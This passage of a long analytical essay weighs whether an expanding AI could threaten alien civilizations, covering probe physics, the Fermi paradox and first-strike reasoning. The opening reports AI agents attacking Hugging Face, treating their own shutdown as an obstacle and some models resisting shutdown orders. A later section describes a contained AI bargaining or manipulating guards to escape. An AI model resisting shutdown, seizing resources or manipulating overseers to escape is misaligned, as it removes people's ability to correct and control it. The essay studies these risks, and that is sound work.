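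METR's account of the attacking agents' motives is provisional because the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and did not check the classification of motives in detail. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the rest ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. The investigation did not examine how training had produced the behaviour.

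The incident does not show how the agents would have responded to an order to stop. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped running at the same moment, probably because some outside process killed them. They don't seem to have expected it, so they had no chance to resist or comply.

### From a few days to millions of years

Existing systems can pursue a goal for days, try to get around obstacles and seek access to resources that might be useful. Some also treat their own shutdown as an obstacle. This is good evidence for part of premise 3, and the behaviour appeared without anyone giving the systems a survival instinct. The evidence that they will resist a clear order to shut down is weaker and comes mainly from Grok 4, since most other models in the maths tests complied almost every time. There is very little evidence that any of them values survival for its own sake.

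These findings could soon be out of date. Palisade and Google DeepMind tested models from 2025, and the commenter who disagreed with Google DeepMind expects training on longer tasks to strengthen models' reasons for avoiding shutdown. The persistence of the agents at Hugging Face fits that prediction, although they were persistent in pursuing a score.

An AI would also need to keep the same goal throughout a long expansion without being reminded of it. In Google DeepMind's tests, a few additional sentences raised Gemini's compliance from 7 to 100 per cent. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents dropped other projects within hours of reading about a promising new method. Systems like these are easy to redirect, which is useful to their operators but would make them unreliable at pursuing one goal while expanding to other galaxies. A superintelligence might be much more stable, but experiments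 on present models give no reason to assume that it would be.

The time scales are also very different. METR's investigation covered less than five days of activity on the main message board, while a journey to Andromeda at the speed of light would take about 180 million times as long. Most agents at Hugging Face wanted a passing score, a goal that can be fully satisfied, and the run ended once they submitted their answers. Such an agent has no use for a result that arrives after its run ends, unless it cares about later agents. Some seemed to care about them, but the benefit they had in mind was a better chance at the same benchmark.

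None of these experiments tested whether an agent stops gathering resources when it has enough. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving an agent a task that needs ten units of computing power and access to 1,000, then recording how many it takes. Taking 12 might be a sensible precaution. If it took all 1,000 and kept looking for more after finishing the task, that would be some evidence for premise 2 as well as premise 3. Researchers would still have to find out whether it had a plan for the extra power or had simply learned in training that more computing power usually helps.

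## How far and how fast an expanding AI could travel

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated that about six hours of the sun's energy would be enough to send self-replicating probes to every galaxy within range. They had human colonists in mind, but the calculation works equally well for an AI. They used the result to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations when there seem to be many places for them to arise.

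Much of the technology they describe doesn't exist, so they ask what known physics allows and what engineers could plausibly achieve over the next few thousand years. They assume people will eventually be able to reproduce anything that happens in nature. They count self-replicating machines and AI as achievable because cells copy themselves and brains think. They also assume machines can take over any task people can do. Nobody has shown that either assumption is true.

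### Dismantling a planet

The energy comes from a swarm of solar collectors around the sun. Machines build the swarm out of the planet Mercury, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. A third of the sunlight becomes useful power, and a tenth of that power goes into launching rock into space. Half of the rock is suitable for new collectors, which take five years to make and put into orbit.

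Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine million joules, so the first square kilometre of collectors could lift about 33 kilograms a second. In five years, it could lift enough rock to build about 670 square kilometres of collectors, which would power the next round. Six such rounds would produce enough collectors to surround the sun. In Armstrong and Sandberg's own calculation, taking Mercury apart takes 31 years, and most of the material is removed in the last four.

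The efficiencies are rough guesses, but they have little effect on the result. If each round multiplied the collectors by 67 instead of 670, the work would still take less than 50 years. The result depends far more on whether machines can run the whole cycle of mining and manufacturing by themselves. Armstrong and Sandberg think a major government could set up a small mining operation on Mercury today, at great cost, but nobody has built a factory that can turn raw rock into another factory. Armstrong and Sandberg also leave open how to cool Mercury's core while taking it apart.

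### Launching the probes

The replicator is the part of each probe that does the copying. Armstrong and Sandberg give it a mass of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They compare it to an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and still grow into a tree that makes more acorns. But the replicator would probably have to start on an asteroid rather than in soil. Their upper limit of 500 tonnes comes from Robert Freitas's 1980 design for a machine that would take 500 years to copy itself.

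A rocket has to carry its own fuel, so they would launch the probe with fixed machinery such as coilguns, which use magnetic coils to accelerate an object along a track. The probe needs a rocket only to brake when it arrives. The table gives their figures for three kinds of braking rocket and for a probe without one. The last two columns show how long the swarm would have to devote all its power to the launches, assuming half of that power reached the probes.

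| Braking rocket | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass | Galaxies in range | Probes per galaxy | Time, 30 g replicator | Time, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 t | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 t | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 24 minutes | 754 years |

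The six hours in the paper's title is the figure for fusion probes. It describes an amount of energy, not a launch schedule, because launching all the probes in six hours would mean firing about 70,000 every second. The probe without a rocket would work only for very distant galaxies, where the expansion of space would have slowed it nearly to a stop by the time it arrived. It would fly straight through a nearby galaxy such as Andromeda.

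On arrival, the replicator would dismantle a planet, build another swarm and launch probes at the stars around it. Armstrong and Sandberg expect two or three generations of replicators to reach nearly every star, because each swarm aims directly at all its targets. Having so few generations would leave few opportunities for copying errors.

### Tracks, brakes and dust

Armstrong and Sandberg say little about how the launcher would work. A coilgun that accelerated a probe at 1,000 times Earth's gravity would need a track more than nine times as long as the distance from Earth to the sun to bring it to half the speed of light. At a million times Earth's gravity, the track would need to be only 1.4 million kilometres long, but the probe and its fuel would have to survive the acceleration. As alternatives, Armstrong and Sandberg mention lasers and particle beams, which could push the probe without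 a track.

Braking becomes much harder as speed rises. "Eternity in Six Hours" estimates that a fission rocket able to stop a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light would weigh about 31 tonnes at launch. A fission rocket able to stop it from 99 per cent of the speed of light would weigh more than Jupiter, so the paper uses antimatter rockets at that speed. Nobody can make or store antimatter in anything like the amounts required.

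The rocket's mass also depends heavily on fuel efficiency. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a fission rocket could extract 90 per cent of the theoretically available energy, and they admit that this may be the least conservative part of their design. They report that current reactor designs could reach over 50 per cent. At 50 per cent, the rocket would have to weigh about 3,400 tonnes instead of 31. An AI with the whole output of a star could still complete the launches in about two days. The rocket might also need less fuel if it used a magnetic sail to brake against the target galaxy's magnetic field.

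On the way, the main danger is dust. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a speck weighing one and a half billionths of a gram would hit with the energy of a grenade, which is the most they assume the probe could survive. To expect one probe to get through, the AI has to send

R = exp(dAρ)

probes, where d is the distance, A is the area of the probe's front and ρ is the number of dangerous specks in each unit of volume. For the most distant galaxies R is about 31, which they round up to 40. This assumes a front of one square centimetre. A five-kilogram probe as dense as iron would have to travel as a rod more than six metres long.

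R is very sensitive to these assumptions. With ten times as much dust, or a probe front of ten square centimetres, it would rise from 31 to about 700 trillion. Even with that much dust, Armstrong and Sandberg's formula implies that 40 probes would be enough to reach a galaxy a tenth as far away, at about 1.3 billion light years, which would leave about four million galaxies in range. They therefore seem too pessimistic when they write that this much dust would make it difficult to get beyond the Local Group, the small group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and Andromeda. An AI could also lower R by flying more slowly. They estimate that R is below 2 at 80 per cent of the speed of light.

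The probe would also have to work after millions or billions of years in space. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, suggests making it resistant to damage, able to repair itself, or full of spare parts. Extra probes would make up for independent failures but not for a design flaw they all shared. The AI couldn't test a million-year flight before the first launch, and if it sent a few test probes to Andromeda at 90 per cent of the speed of light, it would have to wait about 5.3 million years to hear whether they had worked.

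### The limit set by expanding space

Waiting that long would put some galaxies permanently out of reach, because the space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. Ord writes that, under the standard model of cosmology, distances between groups will eventually double every 12 billion years. A beam of light will then pass half as many galaxies in each 12-billion-year period as in the one before. If we measure distances as they are when the beam sets out, it covers about 8.7 billion light years in the first period, 4.3 billion in the second and 2.2 billion in the third. The total never exceeds 17.3 billion light years, however long the beam travels.

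A beam of light that leaves Earth today can reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. This limit is slightly lower than it will be in the distant future because space is now expanding faster in proportion to its size. Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie within the limit, less than 5 per cent of those we can observe. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025). Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes could reach only 4.13 billion galaxies at the highest speed they consider. Their figure is lower partly because their probes travel slower than light and partly because they count only bright galaxies.

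A probe that kept moving at half the speed of light relative to the galaxies around it could reach about 8.2 billion light years, half as far as light can. But the expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe, and Armstrong and Sandberg's probes reach only about 4 billion light years if they start at half the speed of light. An AI could make up the difference by stopping at galaxies along the way and launching new probes at full speed. It would then reach about eight times as many galaxies but need more generations of copies.

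Every year of delay puts about three more galaxies out of reach, or about one part in five billion of the total. Ord calculates that a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies, a billion years about 20 per cent and 10 billion years about 80 per cent. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, would remain. If the AI tested its probes on Andromeda, it would therefore lose about 0.1 per cent of the galaxies it could have reached. Unless it feared that rivals would reach the galaxies first, it could prepare for millions of years with little loss.

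The journeys themselves would take much longer. Even at the speed of light, reaching the nearer half of these galaxies would take up to 30 billion years, more than twice the present age of the universe. Many of the civilizations that an AI from Earth might harm may therefore not exist yet.

The limit exists only if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Cosmologists attribute the acceleration to dark energy, which they describe using w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. In the standard model, w is −1, and Ord wrote in 2021 that the best estimates were within about 10 per cent of this. If w were above −1/3, there would be no limit to the number of galaxies an AI could reach, although most of the matter might have decayed before it arrived.

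### How much warning the inhabitants would get

Light from a launch d light years away arrives after d years. A probe moving at a fraction v of the speed of light arrives after d/v years. The inhabitants can therefore have at most

d(1/v − 1)

years between first being able to see the launch and the arrival of the probe.

| Probe speed (share of light speed) | Warning at 1,000 light years | Warning in Andromeda, at 2.5 million light years |
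|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 years | 2.5 million years |
| 80% | 250 years | 625,000 years |
| 90% | 111 years | 278,000 years |
| 99% | 10 years | 25,000 years |

The formula ignores the expansion of space, which makes little difference at these distances. Over billions of light years, expansion lengthens the warning because it stretches the gap between the light and the slower probe.

If the AI's probes travelled at 90 per cent of the speed of light, a civilization in Andromeda would have almost as long to respond as our species has existed, but only if it noticed the danger as soon as it became visible. The earliest sign would be a single star fading over a few years as solar collectors surrounded it and gave off waste heat in the infrared. Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that humans would notice one such star in a distant galaxy. They also think we would be lucky to detect the radiation from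 a braking probe, because braking would be brief.

The AI's spread through the Milky Way would be easier to see. If it moved from star to star at a tenth of the speed of light, starting when it launched its probes, a civilization with 278,000 years of warning could watch the darkened region grow to a radius of about 28,000 light years, a large part of the galaxy, before the probes arrived. With 25,000 years of warning, it would see the region grow to a radius of only about 2,500 light years.

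An AI that wanted to surprise its neighbours could give them no warning. Ord points out that it could delay any visible activity in each galaxy until the light from it could no longer reach them before its probes did. The starlight lost during the wait would be only a small part of each star's energy, so a patient AI might not mind. The figures in the table therefore assume an AI that doesn't know anyone is watching or doesn't care.

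Even an expansion that did not try to hide would be much closer than it looked. By the time light from its beginning reached us, an expansion at half the speed of light would already have covered half the distance to us, and one at 90 per cent of the speed of light would have covered nine-tenths. This affects how much territory a younger civilization could still claim. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2016) finds that almost any plausible sighting of an expanding civilization means that the observers' own future expansion will be limited to some extent. He also finds that a higher practical speed limit helps the newcomer only up to a point.

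A simple case shows why. Suppose that space isn't expanding, both civilizations travel at the same speed, and the newcomer sets out as soon as it sees its rival start to expand. At half the speed of light, they meet a quarter of the way from the newcomer's home to the rival's. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, they meet only a twentieth of the way there, because the rival has already covered most of the distance by the time the newcomer sees it start. Higher speed can still help the newcomer expand in other directions.

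### Sending a message instead of a probe

A message could travel faster than any probe and would not need to slow down on arrival. In the early 2000s, the physicist Richard Carrigan warned that signals found by SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, might contain harmful code. Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) quotes his main point, that even present technology can send large amounts of information cheaply at the speed of light. The message could easily be too long for its purpose to be apparent to the recipient.

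Turchin describes how an alien AI could use a message to get itself built on another planet. A beacon would attract attention, and a series of pictures would teach the sender's language. The message would then include bait, such as advanced technology, along with plans for a simple computer and a program to run on it. The program would be a small AI that could learn quickly while keeping its original goals. Once in control, it could turn the planet into another transmitter.

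Turchin expects messages of this type to outnumber honest ones, as spam outnumbers honest email. But these messages would multiply only if each transmitter led, on average, to more than one new transmitter. He also thinks the attack would make most sense for an AI whose spacecraft were much slower than light. In the same time, a message covers eight times the volume of a probe travelling at half the speed of light, but only about 3 per cent more than a probe travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light.

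A signal sent in all directions needs 100 times the power to reach ten times as far at the same strength. A narrow beam needs less power, but the sender has to know where to point it and keep it pointed there until somebody is listening. Turchin thinks a civilization is vulnerable only between building computers and building its own AI, which for humanity means roughly the first half of this century. If this period lasts 100 years and could begin at any time in a billion years, a 1,000-year transmission would overlap with it in only about one case in a million. An AI with a star's power could keep transmitting to many planets for millions of years, but a probe could travel to a planet and wait there.

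Some critics doubt that the attack would work even if we detected the signal. iTnews' *ET could hack internet* quotes Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute, who said that the radio searches averaged the signals they received and so lost any detailed message. That would keep us from reading a message by accident, but astronomers who found a beacon would presumably build a receiver to record the rest. Others argued that alien code couldn't run on our computers because it would have to match their particular logic, an objection that Carrigan had discussed in *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004). This is a good reason not to fear a virus that spreads by itself, but it doesn't apply to Turchin's message, which contains plans for its own computer that people would have to build.

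The outcome would then depend on the receiver's caution. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, argue that no procedure is certain to make a complex message safe. People could print a simple picture and study it on paper, but a compressed message might take billions of steps to unpack, so a computer would have to run instructions that the sender wrote.

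Hippke and Learned imagine isolating that computer on the moon, with remote-controlled fusion bombs to destroy it if necessary. The AI might still bargain its way out. It could offer a cure for cancer in return for slightly more computing power, or speak privately to a guard whose daughter is dying. The cure might consist of plans for tiny machines that nobody understands. Isolation has already proved hard to maintain with much weaker systems, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

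They also argue that if the AI has some chance of escaping in every period, it will eventually escape. This is true if the chance stays the same and the experiment never ends. But if the chance were 1 per cent each year, the AI would have about a 10 per cent chance of escaping within ten years, after which the guards could destroy the machine. Destroying it wouldn't undo anything people had already built from its instructions.

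A cautious government could delete the message, but Hippke and Learned note that containment would be impossible if the signal repeated and amateurs could pick it up. They add that most SETI scientists favour sharing any signal they find. Hippke and Learned still consider the risk very small and the possible benefits very large, and strongly encourage people to read any message that arrives.

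## Whether other civilizations exist within reach

An AI that could reach billions of galaxies would harm nobody in them if they were empty and would have stayed empty without it. Nobody knows whether they are empty. Earth is the only place known to have life, and astronomers have found no sign of technology anywhere else.

The Fermi paradox goes back to 1950, when the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" Our galaxy has so many stars that even a modest chance of a civilization around each would produce many civilizations, and some should have spread. According to *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), a technological civilization would need 1 million to 100 million years to spread through the galaxy, whose disk is about 10 billion years old. An early civilization could have settled it many times over by now. The paper suggests that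 none has done so because civilizations can't keep growing exponentially. This explanation works only if it applies to practically all civilizations, since a single exception could fill the galaxy.

The Great Filter is Robin Hanson's name for whatever step or steps stop nearly all lifeless matter from becoming an expanding civilization. The filter may lie in our past, for example if life hardly ever begins, or in our future, if civilizations like ours nearly always fail before they spread. If life hardly ever begins, an AI from Earth would find dead planets, but if civilizations are common and stay at home, it could find many inhabited ones.

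### How much we don't know

The usual way to estimate the number of civilizations in the galaxy is the Drake equation:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

Here N is the number of civilizations we could detect now, and R is the number of stars that form each year. The next factors are the share of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, and the shares of those planets that go on to develop life, intelligence and detectable technology. L is the number of years a civilization stays detectable.

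People usually estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying together a single best guess for each factor. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses a toy example to show how misleading this can be. Suppose the chance of a civilization arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. A best guess of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or 100 civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance of that galaxy being empty would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if we draw the nine factors at random from their ranges, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time. The average is still 100 civilizations because a few very crowded cases pull it up. The median is about nine, and several low factors together can easily bring the expected number below one.

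The real uncertainties are much larger. Sandberg and colleagues randomly recombined other researchers' published guesses and found a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy. They then made their own estimates, based on their judgement of what scientists know about each factor. For the rate at which life begins, they chose a median of one origin per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. This implies about a one in three chance that life begins on fewer than one in 10²⁰ such planets. The resulting mean number of civilizations in the galaxy was 27 million, but the median was 0.32.

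How much the absence of any sign of aliens should change these results depends heavily on which observation the researchers use.

| Evidence taken into account | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization found around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilization using most of a galaxy's starlight, in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
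| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row is based on the assumption that civilizations able to settle the galaxy tend to do so. If AIs tend to expand without limit, we should therefore expect few neighbours for an AI from Earth to harm. Many more neighbours could exist if expansion is rare, but an AI from Earth would then threaten them only if it behaved unlike most others.

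The range of 50 orders of magnitude is a judgement, and the conclusion depends mostly on it. Sandberg and colleagues show that making life ten billion times more likely to begin has little effect, because so much of the range lies at even lower probabilities. But if astronomers found life on Mars that had started independently of life on Earth, most of the range would become implausible.

An expanding AI's probes could reach less than 5 per cent of the galaxies we can observe, so the chance that nobody lives in that region today is higher than the chance that we are alone in the observable universe. But N counts the civilizations at one moment, while probes would keep arriving for tens of billions of years, so a region that is empty now may be inhabited when they reach it. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes a reply from Toby Ord, who thinks it is "more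 likely that we are alone in the affectable universe", the part of the universe that we could ever influence. He still considers the alternative plausible enough to be worth studying.

### Humanity's early arrival

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimate that expanding civilizations, which they call "grabby", already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. In their model, these civilizations all spread at the same constant speed, visibly change the space they take, and stop only where they meet each other.

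Their main evidence is how early humanity appeared. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, but some small stars will shine for trillions of years. That extra time matters because evolution may have to complete several "hard steps", each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are *n* hard steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to T to the power *n*. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilization. Most civilizations should therefore arise far in the future.

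If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, nearly every version of the calculation puts us among the earliest 1 per cent. Hanson and colleagues explain this by arguing that expanding civilizations will soon have taken all the space, so any civilization that arises in empty space has to arise early.

Their model has three parameters. One is the number of hard steps, which they estimate from Earth's history. If there were *n* hard steps and Earth had about 5.4 billion years to produce a civilization, each step should take 5.4/(*n* + 1) billion years on average, and so should the time left over at the end. Earth will probably remain habitable for complex life for another 1.1 billion years, which suggests about four steps. Life seems to have taken about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests about 12. They use six as a middle estimate and treat anything from three to 12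 as plausible.

Hanson and colleagues estimate how often expanding civilizations begin by treating our own date as a random draw from the dates when such civilizations begin. They estimate the speed of expansion from the fact that we don't see any. In their model, other civilizations would already control a third to a half of the universe at a typical starting date, and if those civilizations spread slowly, their territories would look larger than the full moon in our sky. Speeds below a third of the speed of light are very unlikely in the model, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that the real speed is more than half the speed of light.

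With six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, humanity's descendants would have a 50 per cent chance of meeting another expanding civilization between 0.5 and 2.2 billion years after setting out. With a power of 12 and expansion at three-quarters of the speed of light, the range is 0.2 to 0.9 billion years. Each civilization would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If there were one civilization per million galaxies, neighbours would be about 800 million light years apart at the model's density of galaxies. An AI from Earth would therefore meet rivals long before the expansion of space stopped it from going further.

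The civilizations inside its territory would be the quiet ones that never expanded. Hanson and colleagues leave open how many quiet civilizations there are for each expanding one, but they calculate that the ratio would have to be above 10,000 for us to expect even one other civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy. If quiet civilizations last a million years, the ratio would have to be above 10 million for us to expect one there now.

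Suppose that about 1,000 quiet civilizations arise, on average, in the space that each expanding civilization eventually takes. But with six hard steps and lifetimes of a million years, only about one in 2,000 of the quiet civilizations born so far would be alive today. An expanding AI might take a million galaxies without meeting a living civilization. It would meet many more if quiet civilizations typically last billions of years.

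The model has several weaknesses. Humanity is not nearly so early if planets around small stars can't support life, for instance because of stellar flares. Hanson and colleagues reply that ocean planets would avoid many of these problems, and that small stars would have to be almost entirely lifeless to explain away our earliness. They calculate that, assuming six hard steps, we would be among the earliest 11 per cent even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years. But that is about a one in nine chance, which is hardly unlikely enough to need an explanation.

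They also acknowledge that real civilizations might spread at different speeds, stop spreading, or die out, and that their formula for when civilizations arise is least accurate if we are among the first. If expanding civilizations change their surroundings too subtly for us to notice, we can't infer their speed from an empty sky.

S. Jay Olson had earlier used the lack of visible alien civilizations to estimate how fast such civilizations expand, and the date of humanity's appearance to estimate how often they appear. His model of when civilizations appear was more detailed than that of Hanson and colleagues, and it didn't include the hard steps. Because Hanson and colleagues borrowed his method of estimating speed and rate, agreement between the two models isn't independent confirmation.

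The results of Hanson and colleagues also conflict less with those of Sandberg and colleagues than they seem to. Sandberg and colleagues give substantial weight to the possibility that life almost never begins, which Hanson and colleagues effectively leave out by treating us as a typical example of the civilizations that expand. If there are no other civilizations, there was no deadline for ours to appear, and our early date has another explanation or is a coincidence.

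### AI as the Great Filter

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) proposes that civilizations usually destroy themselves with AI before they can settle a second planet. They might let AI run their weapons and accidentally start a nuclear war, or a superintelligence might release a deadly virus because it finds its makers a nuisance. Garrett thinks that settling several planets would offer some protection, but that AI develops much faster than space travel. He therefore expects a civilization to remain detectable for only 100 to 200 years. If the other terms in the Drake equation have optimistic values, one new civilization appears in the galaxy per century, so only one or two would be detectable at any time.

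*Could AI be the Great Filter?* (Bailey, 2023) raises the same possibility. But Al-Sibai's news report on the paper, *Paper Claims AI May Be a Civilization-Destroying "Great Filter"*, contains a warning against signalling our existence to an extraterrestrial AI. This warning makes sense only if some AIs outlive their makers, and those AIs could spread.

In *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (2012), Gregory Lewis argues that unfriendly AI (UFAI) can't explain why we see no expanding life, because an AI that destroyed its makers and then expanded would itself count as expanding life. If this happened regularly, we should see such AIs spreading, or they should already have destroyed us. Lewis took the idea from a remark by Hanson that a hostile superintelligence should be visible.

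Garrett's filter works as an explanation only if AIs nearly always die as well as the civilizations that built them, or at least don't spread through the galaxy. At his rate of one new civilization per century, 100 million civilizations would arise in 10 billion years. If just one in a million had produced an AI that settled the galaxy, there would have been about 100 such AIs. Garrett accepts that machines would be well suited to spreading through the galaxy, and his conclusion refers to the deaths of both biological and "post-biological" civilizations.

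Bostrom argues that a technology can be the Great Filter only if virtually all advanced civilizations discover it and it almost always leads to existential disaster (quoted in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, 2017). For AI to be the filter, it must also be true that almost nothing expands after the disaster. Turchin suggests that AIs might be unstable and shut themselves down. If so, an AI from Earth would probably do the same, and it would be very dangerous to us but not to other civilizations.

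The AIs might also spread without our noticing. Popov argued in a 2026 article that a rational AI would have no reason to expand. In response, *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) agrees that people want to explore space partly for prestige, a motive an AI may lack. But it argues that what is rational depends on an agent's goals, and that an AI that wanted to preserve life or knowledge could have good reason to send out small, inconspicuous probes. Our failure to see large structures around other stars is only weak evidence against such AIs. They would also be less dangerous to others than AIs that used up stars.

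Katja Grace connected the Great Filter to AI risk in *SIA Says AI Is No Big Threat* (2010). SIA is the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. It therefore favours a filter ahead of us, because many civilizations would then reach our stage before failing, whereas few would reach it if the filter were behind us. An AI that expands can't be that future filter, so AI is less likely to be what usually destroys civilizations like ours.

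The self-indication assumption is disputed, and Sandberg and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about where the filter lies. When they take into account that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy, their median estimate for the share of habitable planets that develop life falls from 0.64 to about 3 in 10³⁸, while their median for how long civilizations last stays at around a million years. They attribute this difference to our much greater uncertainty about the origin of life. On their account, the silence is mostly evidence that life is rare, and only very weak evidence about whether AI will destroy us.

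### What we could not have seen

Commenters on Lewis's post pointed out a gap in his argument. Civilizations like ours can arise only in places that no expanding AI has reached. Probes travelling at almost the speed of light also give very little warning, so hardly anyone can see a fast expansion before it reaches them.

A simple calculation shows how much the speed matters. After a time *t*, light from the launch has filled a sphere with radius *ct*, where *c* is the speed of light. Probes moving at a fraction *v* of that speed have filled a sphere with radius *vct*. The share of the larger sphere where inhabitants could see the expansion but had not yet met it is

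1 − v³

A civilization expanding at half the speed of light has not yet reached 88 per cent of the volume of space from which its expansion can be seen. That share falls to 49 per cent at 80 per cent of the speed of light, and to 3 per cent at 99 per cent. The fact that we see no expansions is therefore good evidence against slow ones in our part of the universe, but weak evidence against very fast ones.

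AI still seems an unlikely filter, because fast AIs would also have left very few places for us to arise. Suppose there are a million galaxies like ours, 100 early civilizations arise in each, and each civilization has a 10 per cent chance of producing an AI that takes over its galaxy. Only about 27 galaxies would remain untouched. If only one early civilization arose in each galaxy, about 900,000 would remain untouched. Even if each untouched galaxy in the first case later produced 100 times as many new civilizations as each one in the second, the second case would still have over 300 times as many newcomers in untouched galaxies.

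We are newcomers in an apparently untouched galaxy, which favours the second case. One commenter adds that this holds whether we count all observers in our position or compare them with the total number of observers. It does not hold if we take our own existence for granted and ask only what we should expect to see. If the AIs travel fast enough, we would see an empty sky in either case.

In *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Berezin (2018) explains our apparent solitude entirely by observer selection. He proposes that the first life to travel between stars necessarily wipes out all its competitors as it expands, perhaps as unintentionally as a construction crew destroys an anthill. Even if a civilization tried to be careful, its probes might still cause the destruction. A single rogue AI could fill a supercluster with copies of itself, and Berezin thinks nothing could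 stop such an AI from appearing somewhere. On his account, we find ourselves alone because we could exist only if we were first, and if we go on to expand, we will also be the last.

Berezin's proposal does not require a rare step in the origin of life, but it depends heavily on his word "necessarily". He cites a reply by Carl Sagan and William Newman to an earlier version of the argument. They thought intelligent species would foresee the result, limit their own growth and try to destroy any life that did not. Berezin answers that competition is stronger than good intentions. His argument is good evidence that some civilizations would fail to restrain themselves, but it does not show that the first one must.

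He also overstates how much being first would mean. Even at the speed of light, a civilization would take time to reach others, so several could start expanding in different regions before any of them met, as happens in the model that Hanson and colleagues propose. Being alone in our galaxy would therefore not mean that we were the first civilization in the universe or that no others would follow.

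### How old the others would be

Even if another civilization shares our galaxy, it is very unlikely to be at our stage of development. Turchin imagines an alien civilization 100 light years away whose ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light and so would take 1,000 years to reach us. If it can build such ships but has not yet arrived, it must have developed them within the last 1,000 years. Turchin assumes that the ages of civilizations in the galaxy could differ by up to 5 billion years, so the chance of such close timing is 1,000 in 5 billion, or 1 in 5 million.

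The same calculation applies to an AI from Earth and a civilization it might visit. If their difference in age is equally likely to be anything up to 5 billion years, the chance that it is less than a million years is 1 in 5,000. Even a million years is much longer than the few thousand years since people invented writing.

The AI is more likely to meet a near equal if something made civilizations arise at similar times. Hanson and colleagues mention earlier proposals that exploding stars and other violent events once kept much of the galaxy uninhabitable, and that civilizations became more common as these events grew rarer. If the ages differed by only 100 million years, Turchin's odds of 1 in 5 million would become 1 in 100,000. The AI is also more likely to find a near equal if it visits a very large number of civilizations. Among 5 million civilizations of random ages, it could expect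 about one to be within 1,000 years of its own age.

Most of the rest would be either much older or not yet technological. A much older civilization that still occupied a single planet or star system would probably have gone millions of years without expanding, despite being able to. It might also be hiding. *Too Damned Quiet?* (Kent, 2011) suggests that conspicuous civilizations may tend not to survive.

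Earth's history suggests what the AI would find on younger worlds. By Hanson and colleagues' dates, Earth has been habitable for about 4.3 billion years and has had life for about 3.9 billion of them. A probe arriving at a random moment in that time would have had about a 90 per cent chance of finding life, but only about a 1 in 14,000 chance of finding human beings. Turchin puts the chance that an alien arrival would fall in this century at 1 in 40 million. An AI that took Earth apart at almost any earlier date would have prevented our civilization from arising without killing an existing one.

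## Whether self-preservation is a reason to attack a rival civilization

*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) starts from Thomas Hobbes's list of the causes of war, which separates attacks for gain from attacks for safety. An AI has reason to attack for safety only if the target could harm it, now or later.

In *Self-Preservation and Information*, Lane expects instrumental convergence to apply to advanced alien civilizations too, so an AI from Earth might have neighbours that think about safety much as it does.

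### The case for striking first

An AI would find it hard to check a distant civilization's intentions. In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) argue that the two would be unable even to translate each other's messages. They rely on a theory of meaning under which people can learn an unknown language only by interacting with its speakers in a shared setting. Civilizations that only exchange signals can't do this, so neither could make a promise that the other understood.

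An attacker would also be acting on old information. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, calculates that if the galaxy held a million evenly spaced civilizations, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart. An attacker would see its target as it was 200 years earlier, and its weapons would take at least another 200 years to arrive. With 100,000 civilizations, the total delay would be almost 900 years.

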